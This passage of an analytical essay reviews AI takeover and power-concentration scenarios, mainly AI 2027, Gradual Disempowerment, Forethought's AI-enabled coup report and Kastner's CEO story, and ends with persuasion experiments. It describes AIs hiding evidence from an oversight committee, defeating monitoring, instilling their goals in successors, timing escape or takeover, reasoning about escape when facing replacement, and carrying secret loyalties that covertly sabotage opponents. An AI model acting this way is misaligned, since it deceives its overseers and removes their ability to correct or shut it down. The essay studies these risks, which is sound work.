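Two of the ten members could have reversed the result by changing their votes. An agreement with China made before the crisis might have changed more than two votes, because fear of losing the race was the main argument for continuing. Better security might also have helped, since DeepCent was so close behind largely because China had stolen an earlier model. In August, officials and the company had agreed to have an emergency system for shutting down datacentres if anyone detected something suspicious. But they still had to decide how much suspicion was enough,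 and by October they were doing so under pressure from a rival only two months behind.

### Managing the evidence

Agent-4, whose main job is to design its successor, builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November, and the company's monitoring fails. Agent-5 can read the company's emails and chat messages, and it becomes better at office politics than any group of people. It knows very well what evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure none appears. It also produces plenty of evidence for trusting it more, including vivid prototypes of what it could do with more freedom, from running power plants to winning the arms race.

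The committee is delighted and grants Agent-5 more autonomy. *AI 2027* describes persuading the members as fairly easy, because they have already decided that things are probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. They would also rather not learn that they voted wrongly in October. In the courtroom model described earlier, the prosecutor had little room to influence a judge who demanded strong proof. This committee demands very little proof, which gives the AI more room. It also has no source of information that bypasses the AI. A few outside experts, working with older models and reporting directly to the committee, might have provided one.

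China's leader then offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. DeepCent is now three months behind, and he fears both an American attempt at regime change and his own country's AI, which Chinese safety researchers have told him may be misaligned. Most of the American public favours talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods.

In October a two-month lead was judged too small to risk a pause, and in November a three-month lead is judged too valuable to give up. By this reasoning, no lead would ever be the right size for a pause, and Agent-5 doesn't need to invent the argument because the company's leaders already believe it. This is also one of the steps in the story that could more easily have gone another way, because a single person makes the decision, against public opinion and a year before an election. A President with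 one trusted adviser who wanted to hear the Chinese offer might have decided differently.

### From the company into the state

In December, the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. It appears on video calls as a charming avatar, works far faster than any assistant, and explains complicated issues better than any human expert. Most of its users talk to it for hours a day. Within a few months, losing it would feel to them like losing both an essential work tool and their best friend.

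Agent-5 now slants its advice a little and trades favours, for example by telling one official that a certain senator might support their agenda if they worked with her. This is the brokering described earlier, with one broker serving almost everybody who matters. Officials use Agent-5 because they want to do their jobs well and keep up with colleagues who already use it. A few people warn that it is gathering power, but others dismiss them, partly because earlier predictions of AI disasters didn't come true. Legislators might have stopped this by refusing advice from the system they were supposed to regulate, or by keeping enough human staff to manage without it. *AI 2027* treats this December as probably the last month in which people could have kept control.

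In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-5 convinces the American military in 2028 that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and promises better ones within months. The generals are reluctant to take people out of the loop, but they are more worried about losing a war. In Beijing, Chinese AIs make the same case about America. As each side acts on the warnings it receives, the other side's warnings become more accurate. Intelligence gathered without the AIs could have slowed this down. So could direct talks between officers on the two sides, provided the officers didn't rely on their AIs to prepare.

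By 2029 both countries are heavily armed and want peace. The AIs propose that each side replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, that would value the flourishing of both nations. International monitors watch America replace its chips. Inspectors can confirm which system is running on a chip, but no human can tell what its goals are. Both AIs are misaligned, and Consensus-1 is really a compromise between their goals. In 2030 it kills almost everyone. To prevent this at such a late stage, people would have needed a way to examine the goals of an AI much smarter than themselves, and the power to act on what they found, most of which they had already given up.

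The AI doesn't need all seven decisions in the story (trusting Agent-3's advice, keeping Agent-4, freeing Agent-5, refusing the pause, giving officials access, arming the AI, signing the treaty) to go its way, and each one that does makes the next more likely. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent therefore understates the AI's chance of success. At 80% each, the result would be 0.8^7, or about 21%. But even if the two countries had never signed the treaty, for example, misaligned AIs would still have been running their armies. Lifland told AXRP that he considers the outcome overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AIs. The early decisions therefore matter most, and they are also the ones in which the AI uses the least political skill.

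### Why the AI lobbies instead of rebelling

Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid claiming that a superintelligent AI could convince anyone of anything, because they aren't sure it could and expect such claims to put readers off. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 lobbies in ordinary ways, but very well. It can give better advice than any rival lobbyist, and it can quickly produce arguments for a story that many important people already believe. Those people are also busy worrying about voters, jobs and China. *AI 2027* states that the scenario would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

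That seems right for the events of October and November, when the committee and the President mostly persuade themselves. It is harder to accept for 2028. By then politics has become less partisan, people are happy to lose their jobs to machines, and critics often become less suspicious after long talks with Agent-5. Corporate lobbyists have never achieved anything similar. Agent-5 has also delivered an economic boom and a stream of new medicines, which might win over many people even without skilled persuasion. In that case, the later part of the story depends on the boom arriving quickly, which is a separate and uncertain forecast.

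The AI avoids an open coup because it might lose. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt one, but people could probably still shut it down, and it expects to achieve its goals by waiting. For similar reasons, Agent-4 never tries to escape from OpenBrain. Lifland told AXRP that an escaped AI would have far less computing power than the AIs still inside the companies, and that people who noticed it would unite against it. An AI that stayed could take over the company and then the government, and so "direct the most powerful people in the world".

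This argument assumes that the AI has time to wait. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon with a model that didn't share its goals would have much less reason to wait, and Lifland thinks this may be the strongest reason for an AI to escape. *AI 2027* adds in a note that getting caught might not set an AI back much if its developers were racing too hard to fix the problem properly.

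### If two votes had changed

In the slowdown ending, the same committee, with the same evidence, votes 6–4 the other way, swayed by public pressure and the members' own fears. OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts and brings in several dozen outside researchers, five times the expertise it had before. The researchers question isolated copies about their past work and catch them contradicting one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. It goes back to older models and builds a new one, Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read.

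Slowing down lets DeepCent start to close the gap, because Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, while Agent-4 could speed it up 70-fold. To protect the lead, the President uses emergency powers to shut down the rival American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. DeepCent still catches up by December, and OpenBrain only slowly pulls ahead again with its extra computing power.

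In the better ending, people rely on AI advice about as heavily as in the race ending. The chief executive consults Safer-3 on most decisions, and at a summit with China, AIs on both sides steer the talks through earpieces and laptops. The Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its own country. Safer-4, the American AI, reports the whole conversation to the White House, whereas Agent-5 makes a similar deal for itself in the race ending. People are saved because their adviser is honest, but they still depend on it and can't be certain of its honesty. AIs do most of the work on the tests that clear Safer-4.

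The authors don't recommend this path. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to write a happier ending in which humanity had more than a few months to make AI safe, but could not find one whose international politics seemed realistic. He agreed that the slowdown ending needs more luck than one would like. Even in its good outcome, a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials controls superhuman AI, which is itself dangerous.

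### What critics doubted and what the authors changed

One objection to the slowdown ending is that an AI as capable as Agent-4 would not let the committee vote against it. AI 2027 replies that Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but much less good at office politics, and that the committee could have reached its decision out of the AI's sight. It adds that anyone who thinks Agent-4 would have won the vote should consider the race ending more likely. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the hopeful ending depends on Agent-4 mastering AI research before office politics.

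Another weakness is that the story has only one leading company. Lifland conceded on AXRP that the race had begun to look closer while the team was writing, but updating the story would have meant rewriting the whole scenario. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that with three equally good companies, each one's AI might influence only a third of the government. Lifland wasn't sure. He suspects that governments would trust one company's AI more than the others, and that a small lead would grow during a capability explosion. But he agreed that three companies would make power less concentrated, and thought that an honest AI at one company might help expose a dishonest one at another, if the evidence were clear enough.

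The team has since explored this case in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), where OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind. Close competition would give officials more places to get a second opinion. It would also make the October vote harder for supporters of a slowdown to win, because a company that paused could lose its lead to a domestic rival within weeks.

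Filan also asked why Agent-4 succeeds almost at once in giving Agent-5 the goals it wants, when people find it so hard to give an AI the right goals. Lifland replied that Agent-4 would put perhaps a thousand times more high-quality thought into the problem than people had, and that passing on goals an AI already has may be easier than instilling new ones. He said he was quite uncertain about the second point. If Agent-4 failed, Agent-5 would have no reason to lobby for it, although Agent-5 might be misaligned in some other way.

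Much of the public argument was about dates, so the political steps have had less scrutiny than the forecasts. Lifland said that the title of AI 2027 led many readers to focus on that year. He said the best criticisms, from Peter Johnson and a blogger known as titotal, exposed flaws in the timelines model, some of which the team fixed. He was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios.

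The forecasts have moved in both directions. When AI 2027 came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all human intellectual work, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028. He later moved it to about 2030, and Lifland moved his to about 2035. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

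The largest change came in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which puts this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Agent-4, the equivalent in the scenario, appears in September 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

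They wrote the update quickly, and its main source is METR's judgement about a single company, with the uncertainties described earlier. Even if the date is correct, the politics may not be. But a correct date would mean that a real committee might face a decision like the one in October 2027 with about as little time to prepare. The group would prefer to avoid that, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group was calling for superintelligence to be delayed until 2040.

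### Losing influence without a scheming AI

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control to AIs that have no hidden goals. They first observe that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Votes and laws matter too, but much of their force comes from this dependence.

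AI could gradually end the dependence of firms and governments on people. A firm replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. As wages shrink, the government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so it has more reason to please the companies. It automates its offices and its police, and then no longer needs officials or officers who might refuse a bad order. Each loss makes the others worse. People with less money, for example, have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect their income. They may still vote, but governments can increasingly ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, even if nobody planned it and no AI rebelled.

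Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had described something similar in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part of the essay, society uses machine learning to pursue whatever it can measure. Reported crime falls, though crime itself may not, and people grow richer on paper while losing real control over resources. Some people sense that something is wrong, but countries that hold back fall behind the others. In the second part, some AIs have learned to seek influence, and they behave well until a crisis in which people can no longer correct them. Kulveit and colleagues develop the first part in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but they attribute the problem to institutions no longer needing people, whereas Christiano attributes it to institutions pursuing poor substitutes for what people want. *AI 2027* is closer to Christiano's second part.

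This kind of failure would need different remedies. Agent-4 causes the harm in the race ending because it doesn't share OpenBrain's goals. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people could lose out even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, because the harm comes from competition among the owners. Whistleblowers would have no incriminating memo to leak, and winning a single vote wouldn't solve the problem.

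Influence through ordinary politics would also probably unfold more slowly. In *AI 2027*, about two months pass between the committee's vote and people's last real chance of control. Gradual disempowerment can happen only as fast as firms and governments replace people, which would probably take years even with excellent AI. A capability explosion would shorten that time, but it could also cause a faster loss of control, like the one in *AI 2027*, before then.

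The main objection is that people with faithful AI advisers should foresee this and stop it while they still have votes, property and courts. People can lose their economic usefulness without losing political power. Pensioners produce little, yet democracies spend heavily on them. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes often neglect their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

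These examples show that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, though neither is a close match. Pensioners have working relatives and were once workers themselves, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country. Seeing the problem may also not be enough, because a country that kept people in jobs AI could do better might fall behind one that didn't. The objection is strongest where countries can agree on common limits, or where one is rich and secure enough to accept some loss. It also depends on voters acting early, while AI is making many of them better off.

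## What if the AI's influence served one person?

An AI that does exactly what its developers intended could still be dangerous if they intended it to put one of them in charge of the country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The report was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

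In *AI-enabled coups*, a shorter post announcing the report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare such a coup with takeover by a misaligned AI. In both cases, people build a superhuman AI that seizes power, either for itself or for the few people who control it. Davidson et al. consider coups about as important as AI takeover but much more neglected. They have in mind AIs that beat top human experts at persuasion, political strategy, hacking and weapons design, far beyond anything available in April 2025.

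### Doing without supporters

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. According to Forethought, AI could weaken this protection through AI workforces loyal to a leader, secret loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities.

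People could openly make an AI workforce loyal to a leader through choices that seem reasonable at the time. In one of Forethought's examples, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers argue this would make it less productive. In another, a popular president replaces staff throughout the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first. The press objects and officials resign, but the courts allow it. An army might also rush to buy robot soldiers during an international crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding what they should do when the two conflict.

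No simple rule would prevent all this. Leaders have legitimate authority, and an AI that refused too many orders would be bad at its job. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what is legal, and the AI would have to side with one of them. Loyal AI workers would also reduce a leader's need to persuade people. A president who had replaced a department's officials with them would not have to talk those officials into carrying out a bad order or worry about them leaking it.

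An AI has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Forethought compares such an AI to a human spy, except that a whole workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. The most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign power might also secure an AI's loyalty. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. In 2025 their deception was still crude and easy to discover, and training one took so much technical work that it would have been hard to do this to a prominent model without colleagues noticing.

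Automated AI research would remove much of that difficulty, because an executive could have AI systems do the work and no engineer would need to know. Once one generation of models was loyal, it could pass the loyalty on to the next, so a model that never left the company could affect the AI systems that a ministry or an army bought years later. Detection methods should improve as well, so Forethought doesn't assume that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one. But an outside auditor whose AI was much weaker than the company's would be at a disadvantage.

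The third risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. If everybody had an equally good political strategist, the strategists' influence would largely cancel out. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) explains why a capability explosion might end that balance. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, and their models are fairly interchangeable. When progress speeds up, a lead of the same length means a much larger difference in ability. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the present rate. Everyone else might then have no AI good enough to check the leader's, and governments might have to rely on the leader's AI, for example Claude, to protect them from that same AI.

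Access could also narrow inside a company, partly for good reasons. A company worried about misuse will keep its most dangerous capabilities away from the public and most of its staff. Its chief executive may be exempt, or may demand an exemption to work faster. Many researchers now need the best models to do their jobs, but they would lose that access if AI replaced them. Restricting access to prevent misuse could therefore leave a few insiders with capabilities that nobody else had or even knew about.

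Forethought describes what a head of state might do with such an advantage. He brings all advanced AI development into one government agency, citing national security, and keeps the best AI political strategists for himself. His party wins landslides with messages tailored to each group of voters. He prosecutes opponents selectively, then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, hardly anyone can oppose him. Elected leaders have weakened democracies in similar ways without AI, but they needed many capable helpers, some of whom had doubts.

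### Different advice for friends and opponents

The three risk factors reinforce one another. An AI workforce that openly obeys a chief executive could build the secretly loyal models. Even if everybody used the same product, those models could then create exclusive access by giving full help to the person they serve and slightly worse help to everybody else. That person's opponents would lose by following advice they had paid for.

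Forethought's best illustration of influence over decision-makers is a hypothetical military coup in which most officers still make their own decisions. The officers can choose from several AI advisers, but nearly all use the same one because it is better than the others. A few senior officers become convinced that the civilian government is endangering the country. They gain control of the adviser and use it to tell the whole officer corps at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The conspirators occupy the main government buildings, and no one in the military seriously resists.

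This works because an officer's best choice depends on what other officers will do. Suppose that each would resist if at least half of the others did, and would otherwise stay in barracks. Whatever they all expect then comes true, so the coup fails if they expect resistance, but they all stay in barracks if they expect the others to. The AI needs only to change everyone's expectation at the same moment, which depends more on being their shared source of information than on being eloquent. An officer who checks with a colleague hears the same false report, because the colleague relies on the same AI. Conspirators have long tried to do this by seizing the radio station, but listeners knew who had probably seized it. Officers would have less reason to suspect an AI adviser that had served them well for years.

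The lie in this example has to hold for only a few hours, and it concerns something that officers can't see for themselves. But an AI trying to make one man the most powerful person in the country over several years would have to hide its favouritism through many elections, appointments and quarrels.

### A chief executive's quiet rise

Alex Kastner tells a story of that longer kind in AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025). It borrows OpenBrain, its AIs and its dates from *AI 2027*, but here the AIs serve the company's chief executive. The story rests on four assumptions:

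- Developers solve alignment in time, so that the leading AIs have the goals their developers meant them to have.
- Finding out what goals an AI has remains harder than giving it goals, so nobody catches the plot.
- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The chief executive is hungry for power and takes the opportunity when it comes.

Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can tell what an AI's goals are, it is hard to see how developers could be sure they had instilled the right ones. He thinks the combination is still a fairly common view inside the leading companies, while safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about alignment. The commanding lead in the story is only three to six months, close to the gap Cotra describes today. This assumption therefore depends less on one company widening its lead beforehand than on how much a few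 months' lead matters once AI does the research.

He leaves readers to judge how dubious the last assumption is. OpenAI's founders took the possibility seriously. In an email made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued against any arrangement "where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

Members of the AI Futures team put the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming no AI takes over for itself. Their estimate would be higher if it included small groups. Someone who thought an AI takeover was 50% likely would halve the 2% to 20% range, giving an overall chance of between 1% and 10%.

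The story begins in July 2027. The executive founded OpenBrain to cure cancer and perhaps end ageing, and he also likes being in control. He expects the government to take notice soon and push him aside. He isn't comfortable asking an engineer to do something close to treason, so he discusses the idea with a private version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request. The more they talk, the more feasible it seems. In August he orders the AI to make OpenBrain's next models loyal to him, and the company's monitoring fails. He tells himself that he can decide later whether to use them.

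Much of the harm in this first step comes from the AI's willingness to help, since nobody has persuaded the executive to want power. With only human staff, he would have had to confide in someone who might have refused, talked him out of it or called a journalist. The decision also feels smaller than it is because he thinks he is just keeping an option open.

The President then sets up government oversight that looks strict, creating a committee like the one in *AI 2027*, removing the executive's special access and giving him one vote among several. Some of the other members consider grabbing more power, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the real risks. Any citizen would welcome that advice, but it also protects the executive, who has already grabbed power himself.

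In early 2028 the executive wants to be rid of his American competitors, whose AIs limit what his own can do unnoticed. Agent-5 joins the committee in lobbying for a single national project to stay ahead of China. The President agrees and, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, hands the rivals' computing power to OpenBrain. The rival chief executives don't trust OpenBrain's executive and insist that their own AIs examine Agent-5 for hidden loyalties, but the examination finds none. They remain suspicious, partly out of envy, but officials assume envy is the only reason.

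By late 2028, Agent-5 tells nearly everyone with ambitions how to dress, writes their speeches and suggests what to post online. It does this better for the executive and his allies, and at pivotal moments it quietly sabotages his opponents. It also runs the recommendation algorithms of most social media sites, or writes the code for them, and gives favourable stories about him slightly more reach. People come to see him as the most competent and visionary person around.

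His opponents would struggle to notice the favouritism. Each sees only the advice that Agent-5 gives them, which is still better than anything their human staff could produce. Politicians also lose for many ordinary reasons. To find a pattern, somebody would need to compare the advice given to many people on different sides, and rivals rarely share their strategies.

A politician close to the executive wins the 2028 presidential election and appoints him special adviser. He gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him. When the President bungles a crisis, the executive steps in and resolves it, and when Congress passes a disastrous law, he persuades it to back down. People joke about his dominance before they come to accept it. Chinese diplomats settle the division of Earth and space with him first, and the two presidents then shake hands on it at a ceremony.

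Kastner's first version had a military coup instead. He dropped it because a superintelligence that could win one could probably get the same result less crudely. The executive in the published story could still attempt a coup, since Agent-5 has left hidden weaknesses in the army's autonomous weapons. But he doesn't need to, and an open attempt would cause turmoil and resistance even if it succeeded.

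Even at the end, the executive may not be in charge. According to Kastner, a chief executive who takes power with a loyal AI looks the same from outside as an AI that uses a chief executive and later discards him. The executive can't inspect the AI's goals any better than the government can. Kastner hopes this will deter people from trying. It might deter a cautious person, but the executive in the story isn't cautious.

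A reader pointed out that the AI must learn to deceive the people who check it if it is to hide its loyalty to the executive and pass that loyalty on to its successor. This skill would serve any other goal just as well, and the reader guessed that such training would make the AI misaligned more generally. If so, the executive's plan undermines the first assumption, that alignment works.

### How far could small nudges go?

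When Kastner posted the scenario online, another reader doubted its central mechanism. Slightly sabotaging opponents and slightly favouring one man in the media seemed unlikely to raise his chances by more than a factor of ten. The factor applies to the odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the executive's chance without the AI's help is p, a tenfold increase in the odds makes it

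10p / (1 + 9p)

| Chance without help | Odds without help | Odds with help | Chance with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 to 90 | 100 to 90 | about 53% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | about 9% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 10 to 999 | about 1% |

The critic thought that without a secretly loyal AI, an AI company's chance of taking over was so small that even multiplying the odds by ten would leave success unlikely. The AI would have to multiply the odds by 99 to raise a 1% chance to 50%, and by 999 to raise a 0.1% chance to 50%. Other people are pushing hard for their own candidates, so influence that large would probably have to be forceful, and people would notice it.

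Kastner replied that the executive is not a random person. He starts with wealth and prestige, could plausibly rise in politics with some luck, and can take credit for whatever good Agent-5 does. The critic answered that this was a different story, because if the executive already had a 10% chance, that would be alarming by itself and the secret loyalty would be a distraction. A 10% chance would indeed deserve attention without any secret loyalty, but the table shows that the loyalty would matter most in that case, since it would make him the favourite.

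Others questioned the factor of ten. One reader argued that Agent-5 wouldn't need to be much better at politics than the best people, because there are millions of copies of it. A million expert robots might defeat an army, the reader said, whereas a lone robot would have to be an astonishing fighter. Kastner tentatively agreed. He thought an AI with the skill of a top politician would already have a good chance if it also knew what everybody wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them.

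The critic was not convinced and compared the AI to TikTok. A few years ago the Chinese-owned video app could decide what a huge number of Americans watched, but the critic doubted that it could have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power, because the losers would have noticed that something was wrong. An AI might try to discredit the losers, but it would then be doing something blatant and covering it up, which is riskier than nudging.

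TikTok is a useful comparison for the social media part of the story but a poor one for the rest, because TikTok never wrote both candidates' speeches or advised the President on whom to appoint. The evidence for those other kinds of influence is thinner, though. Another reader noted that plenty of research covers nudging large groups of people, but little shows that an AI could get a particular person to do a particular thing. Kastner's story depends on both, because a small shift among voters could decide a close election, but the committee members who give up their own plans for power have to be persuaded individually.

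Another reply was that some important events are finely balanced, so a small push at the right moment could matter. The example was OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days. The outcome did not look inevitable to the reader. An AI that ran a company's experiments could also slant the results towards the option it preferred, without having to charm anyone. This is a good argument that small nudges sometimes decide outcomes, but it is weaker support for Kastner's scenario, where the nudges have to keep working in one man's favour for years while other people push back.

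The critic's original objection assumed that Agent-5 was better than people at politics, but not vastly better. After somebody pointed out that *AI 2027* rates it "wildly superhuman" at politics by December 2027, the critic agreed that an AI with that much skill would probably succeed, with a chance above 50%, but still doubted that weaker AIs would. The critic also wondered whether *AI 2027* itself depicts so much skill. Its main example is that Agent-5 keeps the race going despite China's generous offer, and the critic thought there was more than a 10% chance that the race would have continued anyway. Making a clear favourite of somebody with less than a 1% chance is much harder.

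That comparison seems the most useful part of the exchange. In *AI 2027*, the committee and the President already want to continue, and the AI mostly has to encourage them. Kastner's AI has to change who holds power, against rivals who badly want it. It would therefore need much more political skill, unless that change was already likely. Nobody in the discussion had measured the skill or the likelihood, and the critic called the factor of ten a low-confidence guess.

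### Chief executives and heads of government

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published pseudonymously in Forethought's newsletter in November, estimates the probability of each main route by which a very small group could take control of humanity's future. It puts the total chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control at about 23%.

The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what those controlling them intend. A reader who was sure of superintelligence but gave alignment only an even chance would put this risk at roughly 11% or 12% overall, separate from the risk of AI takeover. The ranges around the estimate are wide. To reach it, nonplus combined gut feelings about the answer with a simple model whose inputs were also gut feelings, but about narrower questions.

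Heads of government play a part in most of the routes that make up the 23%. In the two likeliest, either an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 of the 23 percentage points. The main reason, according to nonplus, is that a company's own government can notice the company's growing power and intervene.

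Kastner's scenario is meant to avoid that obstacle. His executive never challenges the government openly, and by the time the government restricts his powers, the AIs it relies on already work for him. How much weight to put on the 8% therefore depends partly on whether a government would recognise the danger early. Even if officials detected no secret loyalty, they might decide that a company advising the whole state had become too important, and demand a second supplier or take the company over. A commenter on Cotra's article expects partial or full nationalisation for this reason, with the executive branch deciding much of what the AIs are trained to value. That would make a coup harder for a chief executive but easier for a president.

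A head of government also has less to hide. The president is entitled to give orders to officials and soldiers, and can ask for AI systems that obey them without raising much suspicion. An autocrat doesn't have to win over voters or a legislature at all. Superhuman persuasion matters less in these cases than in Kastner's story, because leaders can get some of what they want by using their authority. It would matter most for a democratic leader who still had to win elections and keep a party in line while removing the checks on the office.

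The 8% falls within the AI Futures team's range of 2% to 20%, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. The team estimated the chance of one person becoming dictator, while nonplus counts any group of fewer than 25 people. The estimates also come from people who read one another's work. Kastner drew heavily on Forethought's report, and all three of its authors commented on his draft. Their shared reasons for worry deserve more weight than the closeness of their numbers.

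Both estimates concern control on a very large scale, which a coup in one country would not automatically bring. Davidson and colleagues think that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States first, or whichever country led in AI, and expand from there. Even Kastner's executive controls only the American share of the future, because China keeps its own superintelligence.

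Kastner believes that a sufficiently concerned government could stop company insiders from making AIs loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. But if most of the danger comes from heads of government, the people in charge of the safeguards may be the ones who most need restraining. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed protections on the way to seizing power. It expects legislators, courts and rival companies to defend some of these protections, because any of them could lose out if someone else seized power.

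## How persuasive are AI systems, in experiments and outside them?

Nobody can test the political skill of the AIs in these scenarios, but researchers have measured how persuasive existing AI systems are in dozens of experiments. They usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have them chat with an AI, and ask again. In the most demanding experiments, AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. But AI has had little visible effect on elections or propaganda. Whether it could sway a minister depends partly on why it does so much better in experiments than outside them.

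### From parity to a clear lead

Early AI systems were about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. They found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

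Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Linch notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that earlier attempts to change such beliefs had achieved far less, but also that the experiment had no human persuaders for comparison. The exact size of the reduction is somewhat uncertain, because the team's analysis process had a flaw, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026). In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that language models could also talk people into conspiracy theories.

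Hölbling and colleagues (2025) pooled seven studies published between 2023 and 2025 and again found AI and people about equally persuasive on average, but the individual results varied greatly. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that most of the variation came from the topic, the model, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. That left open the possibility that the newest models would be more persuasive than people in live conversation.

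AI systems out-persuaded expert humans in the experiments with 6,923 people mentioned earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 18,978 conversations. Most of the team works at Oxford University or the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In three of the studies, each participant rated a British policy proposal, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the table gives the shifts in ratings relative to that group.

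| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

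The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues themselves. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with the public. The best persuader in each expert group could win £1,000. Even so, the AI systems moved people by about 13 points, roughly 50% more than the debaters did. The best individual human fell four points short of the AI average. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after chatting with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after chatting with a person.

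Forty-three of the debaters then came back to learn from the AI that had beaten them. They spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by only about one point, which could be chance. Their gap to the AI systems in the same study narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points. (The 4.6 in the table compares the debaters with AI systems averaged over three studies.)

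A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, whereas an AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI systems to roughly human speed and length, the gap between the systems and the coached debaters closed. The measured difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

So the AI systems beat champion debaters by writing far more in the same time. They were no better at writing a short, persuasive message. The set-up also helped them a little, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their turn. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better than the people they tested. The result therefore falls short of superhuman persuasion as defined earlier.

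### Facts, true or false

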